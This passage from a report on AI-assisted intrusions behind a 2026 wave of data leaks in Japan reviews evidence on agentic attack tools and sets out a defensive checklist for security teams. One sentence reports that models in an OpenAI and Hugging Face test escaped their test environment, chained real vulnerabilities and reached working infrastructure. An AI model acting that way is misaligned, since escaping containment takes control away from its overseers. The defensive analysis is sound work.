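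Anthropic's figures seem to contradict Talos's findings because the two groups measured different things. Anthropic's risk score reflects how worrying an account's use of the model was, and a high score doesn't require a successful attack. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8 percent of the differences between accounts. Talos looked at what the operators had built and whether it worked. A beginner who asks an agent to steal passwords from a live network could get a high score from Anthropic without obtaining any passwords.

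So skill may no longer determine what people attempt but still greatly affect what they achieve. There are exceptions, such as the apparent beginner behind the South Korean bank attacks, who did get customer data.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a more specific assessment by CrowdStrike that attackers with moderate resources are likely to gain the most from AI. They know enough to check what a model writes, but they used to lack the staff to work quickly on many targets. This fits TrendAI's idea of a larger workforce, because extra workers are most useful to someone who can supervise them.

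CSIS also quotes CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, mostly with existing methods. The figure can't show that AI caused the increase. If an established gang starts using a chatbot, all of its later attacks count toward the total, even if it attacks no more often than before.

### Tools written during the intrusion

The two campaigns in Latin America, SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064, are better evidence that AI can change an attack itself. The first was the same operation as the Claude Code attack on Mexican government agencies. Trend Micro reconstructed it from an exposed server that held the attacker's exchanges with an AI agent. According to these records, the attacker broke into six agencies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026. The second campaign targeted Brazilian financial institutions from April 2026,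 and Trend Micro inferred from comments in the attacker's scripts that the attacker used agents.

In both, agents wrote commands and scripts for each task, such as searching the internal network or trying passwords. This is a problem for signature-based detection, in which security software compares files with the fingerprints of known malicious tools. A new script has no fingerprint on file, and the next version will be slightly different.

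That is a real change, but Trend Micro's summary overstates it. The English version says the agents generated tools "rather than relying on pre-built hacking tools", yet it also names four existing tools that both campaigns used. Signature-based software could still have detected those tools.

The attackers also didn't use the agents' scripts to get in. The one in Mexico used a vulnerability scanner to find weak servers, and the one in Brazil exploited vulnerable servers running JBoss, a program for hosting business applications. Some of the victims had secured their systems well enough that the agents couldn't get any further. According to Trend Micro, AI can speed up an attack but can't create a flaw where none exists. Joseph C. Chen wrote this analysis and co-wrote the one on Japan, so the two analyses don't independently confirm each other, though they agree.

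Still, TrendAI's picture of unlocked doors leaves out what happens after an attacker gets in. Suppose an attacker breaks into ten organizations and security software stops eight of the intrusions before any data leaves, resulting in two thefts. If previously unseen scripts reduce the number stopped to four, the same ten break-ins result in six thefts. The agents in Latin America also searched source code, settings and logs for forgotten passwords almost instantly, a job that used to take a person a long time. A small oversight that an intruder would probably once have missed can now give access to another machine.

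### AI and the making of exploits

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a particular flaw. If AI regularly gave attackers exploits for flaws that nobody else knew about, TrendAI's conclusion would be wrong, because attackers could still break into an organization with no outdated systems or default passwords.

In a press release of July 29, TrendAI (2026) announced that groups aligned with China had used generative AI "to sharpen exploits" in the first half of the year. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) explains the phrase. A group called Earth Krahang used AI to improve a publicly available exploit for a plugin used with WordPress, the website software, so that it could scan automatically for vulnerable servers on a large scale. AI increased the number of targets the group could try, but the underlying exploit was already public.

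The same report describes an unidentified group that let Claude Code choose its own steps inside an organization in Thailand. Claude Code tried flaws including EternalBlue (made public in 2017), SMBGhost (2020) and PrintNightmare (2021). A human intruder would have done the same, since old flaws are quick to try and some networks still have them. The report also mentions that the Russia-aligned group Pawn Storm attacked a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office, but it doesn't say that AI was involved.

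Models can do considerably more than this. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 and made it available only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in that ability.

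Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had contributed up to $100 million of free model use to the program, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

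Britain's AI Security Institute also found a large improvement in simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). As Sasaki notes, the simulated networks had no active defenses, and the institute said it couldn't be certain that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised estimate.

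Models have also broken into real systems this way. Talos mentions an incident at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which models escaped from a test environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and got into working infrastructure. The developers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, and no criminals were involved.

None of this shows what AI capabilities the attackers in Japan had, because their models are still unknown. The published details of the three Japanese cases include no flaw that an AI discovered. That is only moderately reassuring, because attacks through previously unknown flaws are the hardest to recognize. Investigators have no published description to match them to, so a victim may never find out how the intruder got in.

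The gap between the best models and what attackers use is also unlikely to last. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a sign that they no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. Talos already reports that some skilled users have built systems to find unknown flaws, which they disclose or sell. CSIS wrote in spring 2026 that fully autonomous attacks were still "largely aspirational", but by autumn people were running ARTEX against banks. Its view that AI was not producing new exploits at scale may soon be out of date.

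The change will probably be visible first in newly disclosed flaws. TrendAI found the Iran-aligned group Earth Vetala scanning for a new Ivanti flaw within days of its disclosure, and CSIS says that scanning now often begins within minutes. Scanning only finds the vulnerable machines, and until recently an attacker might have needed days or weeks of skilled work to write a reliable exploit for them. If an agent can write the exploit on the day the flaw is announced, a company that installs updates once a month may be vulnerable for up to a month, even though it doesn't have the outdated systems that TrendAI describes.

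## What security teams should check first

Faster exploits give companies less time to fix weaknesses, but most of the fixes are familiar. Trend Micro found that attackers still get in through exposed old systems and misconfigurations. A company can check for both without knowing whether the attacker will be a person or an AI agent.

The main official advice on the autumn leaks is an alert that JPCERT/CC published on October 8, *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026). It describes attackers who scan each target for various known flaws, or take configuration and backup files that the owner has left accessible. Others misuse an API, the interface through which an app exchanges data with a company's servers, or exploit a flaw in Metabase, a program for analyzing company data. JPCERT/CC calls its information limited and fragmentary, so attackers are probably using other methods too.

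A week later, after studying several attackers' servers, JPCERT/CC added advice in *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026) for companies with smartphone apps. Cyber Security Cloud searched its traffic records for two suspicious internet addresses and published advice on reading logs. The advice is also useful outside Japan, and Jungco wrote about Case A for security teams across the Asia-Pacific region.

JPCERT/CC doesn't rank its measures. The order below starts with listing the company's systems, because a team can't fix a server it has forgotten, and then puts quick fixes before slow ones. A company that already suspects a break-in should start with the last two checks, because repairs can destroy evidence.

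| Check | Who recommends it | Cases it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List everything reachable from the internet | JPCERT/CC asks companies to include staff systems and analysis tools | A, B, C |
| 2. Remove default credentials and exposed management pages | JPCERT/CC for management pages; default credentials are an inference from Case B | B, C |
| 3. Update or retire old web systems and edge devices | JPCERT/CC and Cyber Security Cloud for updates; retirement is an inference from Trend Micro's findings | C |
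| 4. Find and replace credentials in configuration files | JPCERT/CC for API keys and tokens; the rest is an inference from Case C | C |
| 5. Restrict AI workflow platforms and inference services | An inference from Case B | B |
| 6. Review logs for probing and unusual outbound data | Cyber Security Cloud for the method; JPCERT/CC for detection in general | A, B, C |
| 7. Prepare to isolate systems and report | JPCERT/CC and Sasaki | A, B, C |

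The weaknesses in Case A are unknown, so it appears only beside checks that help against any weakness.

### Everything the internet can reach

A company's records of its internet-facing systems are rarely complete. A subsidiary may rent a server, or a marketing team may pay for a campaign site by credit card, without telling the IT department. Scanning the company's known addresses will miss both. Security teams can find some of these systems in public records of domain names and website certificates, and others in invoices from hosting companies.

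The list of systems to check should include those the company never meant the public to use. JPCERT/CC reports that some of the leaks came from staff management systems and analysis tools. Toshio Nawa, one of the security specialists the Japanese site @IT interviewed in early October for 田渕 (2026), *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”*, warned that information left in disused environments leads to harm. Disused systems are easy to forget because nobody reports a problem when they stop working.

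The list is complete when every entry has a named person who can switch the system off, and a colleague who hasn't seen the list scans from outside and finds nothing new. It will be out of date within weeks, so the company should repeat the scan at least monthly. If a full list will take too long, the team can start with login pages and systems that hold personal data, and repair those before finishing the list.

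### Default credentials and management pages

This check would have closed the way into the map server in Case B. It also hinders an operator like the one in Case C, who used devices' management functions. JPCERT/CC recommends taking management functions off the internet unless the business needs them there.

To test the result, the security team should connect from outside the company's network. The management page shouldn't load, and the manufacturer's published username and password shouldn't work on any account. People often change the main administrator's password but miss a second account used for maintenance, or the separate login for a database behind the web page. A factory reset can also restore the default password months later.

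Changing a password doesn't necessarily log out an intruder, so the team should also end all open sessions and look for accounts that nobody recognizes. Some old devices don't allow password changes. Until the company replaces them, it can block them from the internet and let only a few internal machines connect to them.

### Old web systems and edge devices

JPCERT/CC recommends installing the fixed version of any product with a known flaw. If the manufacturer has stopped producing fixes, the company using the product has to replace or retire it.

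Updating software may not be enough if attackers got in first. They had been exploiting the Metabase flaw since early August, but JPCERT/CC did not warn about it until August 14, so a company that updated that day could already have had an intruder. Updating an online shop may also leave an attacker's code in place. *サイト改ざんの報告、7〜9月は603件で前期の3倍超* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that attackers had planted code in Japanese shops built with EC-CUBE, apparently to steal card details on the purchase page. JPCERT/CC received 603 reports of altered websites from July to September, up from 181 in the previous quarter.

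An update is finished when the device has restarted and reports the fixed version, and the team has checked for signs of earlier entry. Companies that run devices in pairs sometimes update the active one and forget the spare. A retired system should no longer be reachable at its old address. The company should also delete data once its purpose or required storage period has ended, as JPCERT/CC advises, to limit the loss however an attacker gets in.

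If an update has to wait, a company can turn off the vulnerable function or restrict who can connect. A web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, can also block some attacks. Cyber Security Cloud recommends using one and also fixing the flaw. It sells security services, but its advice to fix the flaw is sound.

### Credentials in configuration files

A stolen configuration file can give an attacker a valid login to a system that has no flaws. JPCERT/CC reports that attackers have also used API keys taken in one break-in to get into other systems, so a company has to consider its suppliers' files as well as its own.

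The team should search configuration files, backups and old versions of source code for passwords and keys. Before replacing any that were exposed, it should block outsiders' access to the files, because otherwise an attacker can read the new ones too. The work is finished when the team tries the old credential and the system refuses it. A common mistake is to create a new key and leave the old one active, often because nobody knows which programs still use it. In that case the team can limit what the old key allows, accept it only from certain addresses and monitor its use until it finds those programs. JPCERT/CC recommends giving tokens (temporary keys for an API) few permissions and an expiry date.

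Edge devices deserve priority. According to 春夏冬, a leak of FortiGate credentials included more than 10,000 related to Japan, and JPCERT/CC notified the affected organizations individually. Another of @IT's specialists, Motoki Nishio, said that credentials for almost all of the victim companies had gone on sale shortly before the breaches. Stolen passwords may therefore have been a major cause of the autumn leaks, but criminals may be selling credentials for many large companies at any given time. Judging how much the sales explain would require the same figure for companies that were not breached.

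Keys inside smartphone apps are harder to replace because cancelling one breaks the app for customers who haven't updated. The company can release a new version first and meanwhile limit what the old key can do. JPCERT/CC advises companies not to put secret API keys or other long-lasting credentials in apps. It warns that compiling an app doesn't hide them, and cites a researcher who recovered a private key from a real app and then used the app's live API without the app.

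### AI workflow platforms and inference services

The main reason for this check is that the operator in Case B wanted other people's model capacity. JPCERT/CC's alert doesn't mention AI workflow platforms, but its advice on API tokens applies here too, since model keys work in much the same way.

A platform should require a login and, where possible, accept connections only from the company's network. Each model key should have its own spending limit, and the platform should have access only to the documents and mailboxes its tasks need. To test these controls, the team can compare a week of charges from the model company with the work staff did. It should also set a very low limit on a test key and check that the key stops working at that limit.

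Trial accounts are a common weak point. An employee connects a platform to the company's files for a demonstration, then leaves or loses interest, and the keys still work. Spending alerts may also go to a mailbox that nobody reads. A company that can't restrict a platform immediately can disconnect it from mail and databases and lower its spending limit. An intruder may still use some of the model's capacity, but will get much less of the company's data.

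### Logs of probing and outgoing data

In the attack that Cyber Security Cloud analyzed, each address sent about four requests on average. An alarm set to trigger at 100 requests from one address would not have gone off.

The company recommends looking first for periods with unusually many error responses, because an attacker who tries many things fails often. The next clue is response size. A login API may return one size of response for success and another for failure, so a third size can mean that an attack had some effect. A very large response can mean that data left the system. Data can leave in the reply to an ordinary-looking web request, so a team that watches only for connections the server opens may miss the theft.

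JPCERT/CC recommends rate limits, set separately for functions such as logins, password resets and searches. Limits per IP address would have done little against an attacker with hundreds of addresses. Limits per account work better, and so does a limit on total password resets, although an attacker could deliberately use up that limit and lock out real customers.

A security team can test its logs by picking a server and a day last month and checking how much data the server sent out, and where. If nobody can answer within an hour, the logs aren't good enough for an investigation. Often the only copy of the logs is on the server, where an intruder can delete it, or the logs expire too soon. For September 18 to 28, even Cyber Security Cloud had data from only some of the environments it monitors. If better logging has to wait, the team can copy the existing logs to separate storage the same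 day.

JPCERT/CC and Cyber Security Cloud also published internet addresses that attackers had used. These addresses are worth searching for, but legitimate users may have them now, so a match alone doesn't prove harm.

### Isolation and reporting

JPCERT/CC recommends reviewing what an attacker could reach from a compromised web server, and how the company detects intrusions and responds in the first hours. On one attacker's server, which had no direct connection to the autumn leaks, JPCERT/CC found web shells, small programs that let an intruder send commands through a website. The attacker had apparently installed them inside a target's network, so disconnecting only the first compromised server may leave the intruder on another.

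Sasaki expects AI to leave defenders less time to stop an intruder. He also points out that much of the delay in responding to an incident isn't technical, since companies have to deal with customers, officials and the press. A company should therefore decide in advance who can disconnect a system that earns money, including who can do so at night.

Japanese companies have only a few days to report a leak of personal data. Sasaki wrote in May that, starting in October 2026, critical infrastructure operators would also have to report incidents, including compromised network devices, as soon as they became aware of them. An operator that finds an intruder on its VPN gateway may therefore have to report the intrusion even if no customer data leaked.

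Many companies will need outside investigators, and good ones can be scarce during a wave of attacks, as Sasaki says happened when ransomware spread. Confidentiality agreements make it hard to learn how well a firm handled past cases. Sasaki suggests judging firms by the technical analyses they publish, which is much easier to do before an emergency.

An incident response plan is ready when a colleague who didn't write it can disconnect a test server on a Sunday using only the written instructions. Exercises often uncover basic problems, such as a telephone list stored on the system the team has just isolated. Staff may also erase evidence in a machine's memory by switching it off when they should disconnect it from the network. A company without a plan can begin with one page that lists who decides, how to disconnect each important system and whom to call. JPCERT/CC accepts requests for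 help.

### Defenses that don't have to recognize the tool

Agents that write new scripts for each target weaken defenses that rely on known indicators, especially file fingerprints but also lists of suspicious addresses and program names. Cyber Security Cloud saw what seems to have been one attacker use different software on different sites and disguise some requests as coming from ordinary browsers or phone apps. An agent can also read a web application firewall's refusal and try a different request.

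Endpoint detection software misses less because it checks what programs do as well as what their files look like. But attackers test their tools against it, and JPCERT/CC found traces of attempts to evade it. Companies should keep all these products because attackers still use many old tools, but should expect them to miss more than before.

Cancelling a password, taking a service off the internet, fixing a flaw or deleting data stops any attack script that depends on them, whether the script is new or old. For APIs, JPCERT/CC recommends that the server check whether each user may perform each action, and that companies expect requests from programs other than their own app. With that check, the server can refuse an attacker's request for another customer's record even if the attacker copies the app's behavior perfectly.

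Restricting a server's outgoing connections to a short list of destinations also helps. Trend Micro found an AI-generated backdoor in the SHADOW-AETHER-040 campaign, and a backdoor is of little use if it can't communicate with its operator. The restriction blocks most backdoors, even ones nobody has seen before, but an attacker can get around it if one of the permitted destinations will relay the traffic.

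A decoy account is easy to add. The company creates an account that no employee uses and leaves its password where only an intruder would look. Any login to it is then suspicious, no matter who or what wrote the attacker's tool. This probably works especially well against agents that try every password they find, at least until their operators tell them to be more careful.

These defenses will probably matter more over time. Ken Sajo, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, told Kyodo News in November that AI attacks were still at an early stage and would become more sophisticated, according to The Straits Times.

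### An invented company with 40 services

A hypothetical wholesaler with 400 employees finds that anyone on the internet can reach 40 of its services. Six have no known owner, three others use default credentials, and another five are no longer supported by their makers. The remaining 26 have none of these problems.

On the first day, the team starts with the three default passwords, because an attacker needs no skill to use them and each takes about an hour to fix. It copies the logs before changing anything. It keeps a delivery-tracking page online with a new password and limits access to a building-control panel to the office. The third device, a video recorder, has only nine days of logs, so the team can't rule out an earlier intruder. The team disconnects the recorder and replaces every password stored on it.

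The team then asks all departments and subsidiaries about the six services without owners. One is an AI workflow platform, and the team blocks it immediately because it may hold model keys that nobody is monitoring. The team leaves the other five running for now because one might be handling orders.

Of the five unsupported systems, only an old recruitment site can go offline that day. Two others are for staff. The team restricts these to connections from the office network instead of putting them behind the company's VPN, because the VPN gateway is also unsupported. The gateway and the web shop, which brings in much of the company's income, have to keep running. The team blocks outside access to the gateway's management page, puts a web application firewall in front of the shop and watches both closely. By evening, eight of the 14 services are still open to the internet: the delivery-tracking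 page with its new password, five services without owners, the gateway and the shop.

In the first week, two subsidiaries and the marketing department each claim one of the services without owners. Nobody claims the other three, including the AI platform. The company disconnects them but keeps their disks for two months in case an owner or investigator needs them. The finance department finds the platform's model account on a former employee's expense claims, and the company cancels the account's keys.

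A new VPN gateway arrives on Thursday. The team sets it up with new passwords and doesn't copy over the old configuration file, which an attacker may already have. The team also checks its other systems for stored credentials, starting with the systems that were open to the internet. It begins sending logs to a separate server.

In the first month, the company checks the web shop for planted code and moves it to a supported version. It deletes job applications it no longer has a reason to keep from the recruitment site, then practices isolating a server on a Saturday. These tasks take longer because they need money, testing or other people's time, and the restrictions from the first day make the wait less dangerous.

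With eight services no longer on the internet, a new scan finds 33 instead of the expected 32, because a supplier to one of the subsidiaries put up a test server the week before. The server still has its default password.

### If the organization is on an attacker's target list

A company may hear from the police, a security firm or JPCERT/CC that it is on a target list. JPCERT/CC contacts possible targets and asks them to respond. Criminals can send such warnings too, so the company should first confirm that the message is genuine by calling a number from the sender's official website.

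A company may be listed as a target without having been breached. In September, *サイバー攻撃者の公開ディレクトリから6つの作戦判明* (三村, 2026) described an attacker's exposed folder containing traces of six operations. The attacker had searched for web addresses belonging to Daikin, which makes air conditioners, and the motor manufacturer Nidec, but no breach was confirmed at either company. However, eight of the Japanese companies that GMO confirmed as targets had already announced leaks.

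The company should ask for its own entry on the list, with dates, the systems involved and any results. A domain name on a discovery list suggests someone was looking. A validation report like those in Case A means someone tested a weakness, and it should include the system's response as evidence. A working password or a customer file on the attacker's server is much stronger evidence of a breach.

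Next, the team should save its logs, starting well before the first date in the entry, and find the requests the entry describes. If the system refused them, the team should check whether the attacker later succeeded another way. If the system accepted a login, the attacker got in, even if they took no data. The team needs to look for new accounts, web shells, unusually large responses and connections to other machines. In either case, it should fix the weakness the attacker tested, because other attackers can find it too.

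If the logs don't go back far enough, the company can't rule out a break-in. It should assume an attacker has every credential stored on the tested system and replace them all. It can also ask whoever found the list to search the attacker's server for the company's files, which could prove a theft that its own logs no longer show. It should consider reporting to the authorities without waiting for an answer, because Japan's reporting duty covers suspected leaks of personal data as well as confirmed ones.
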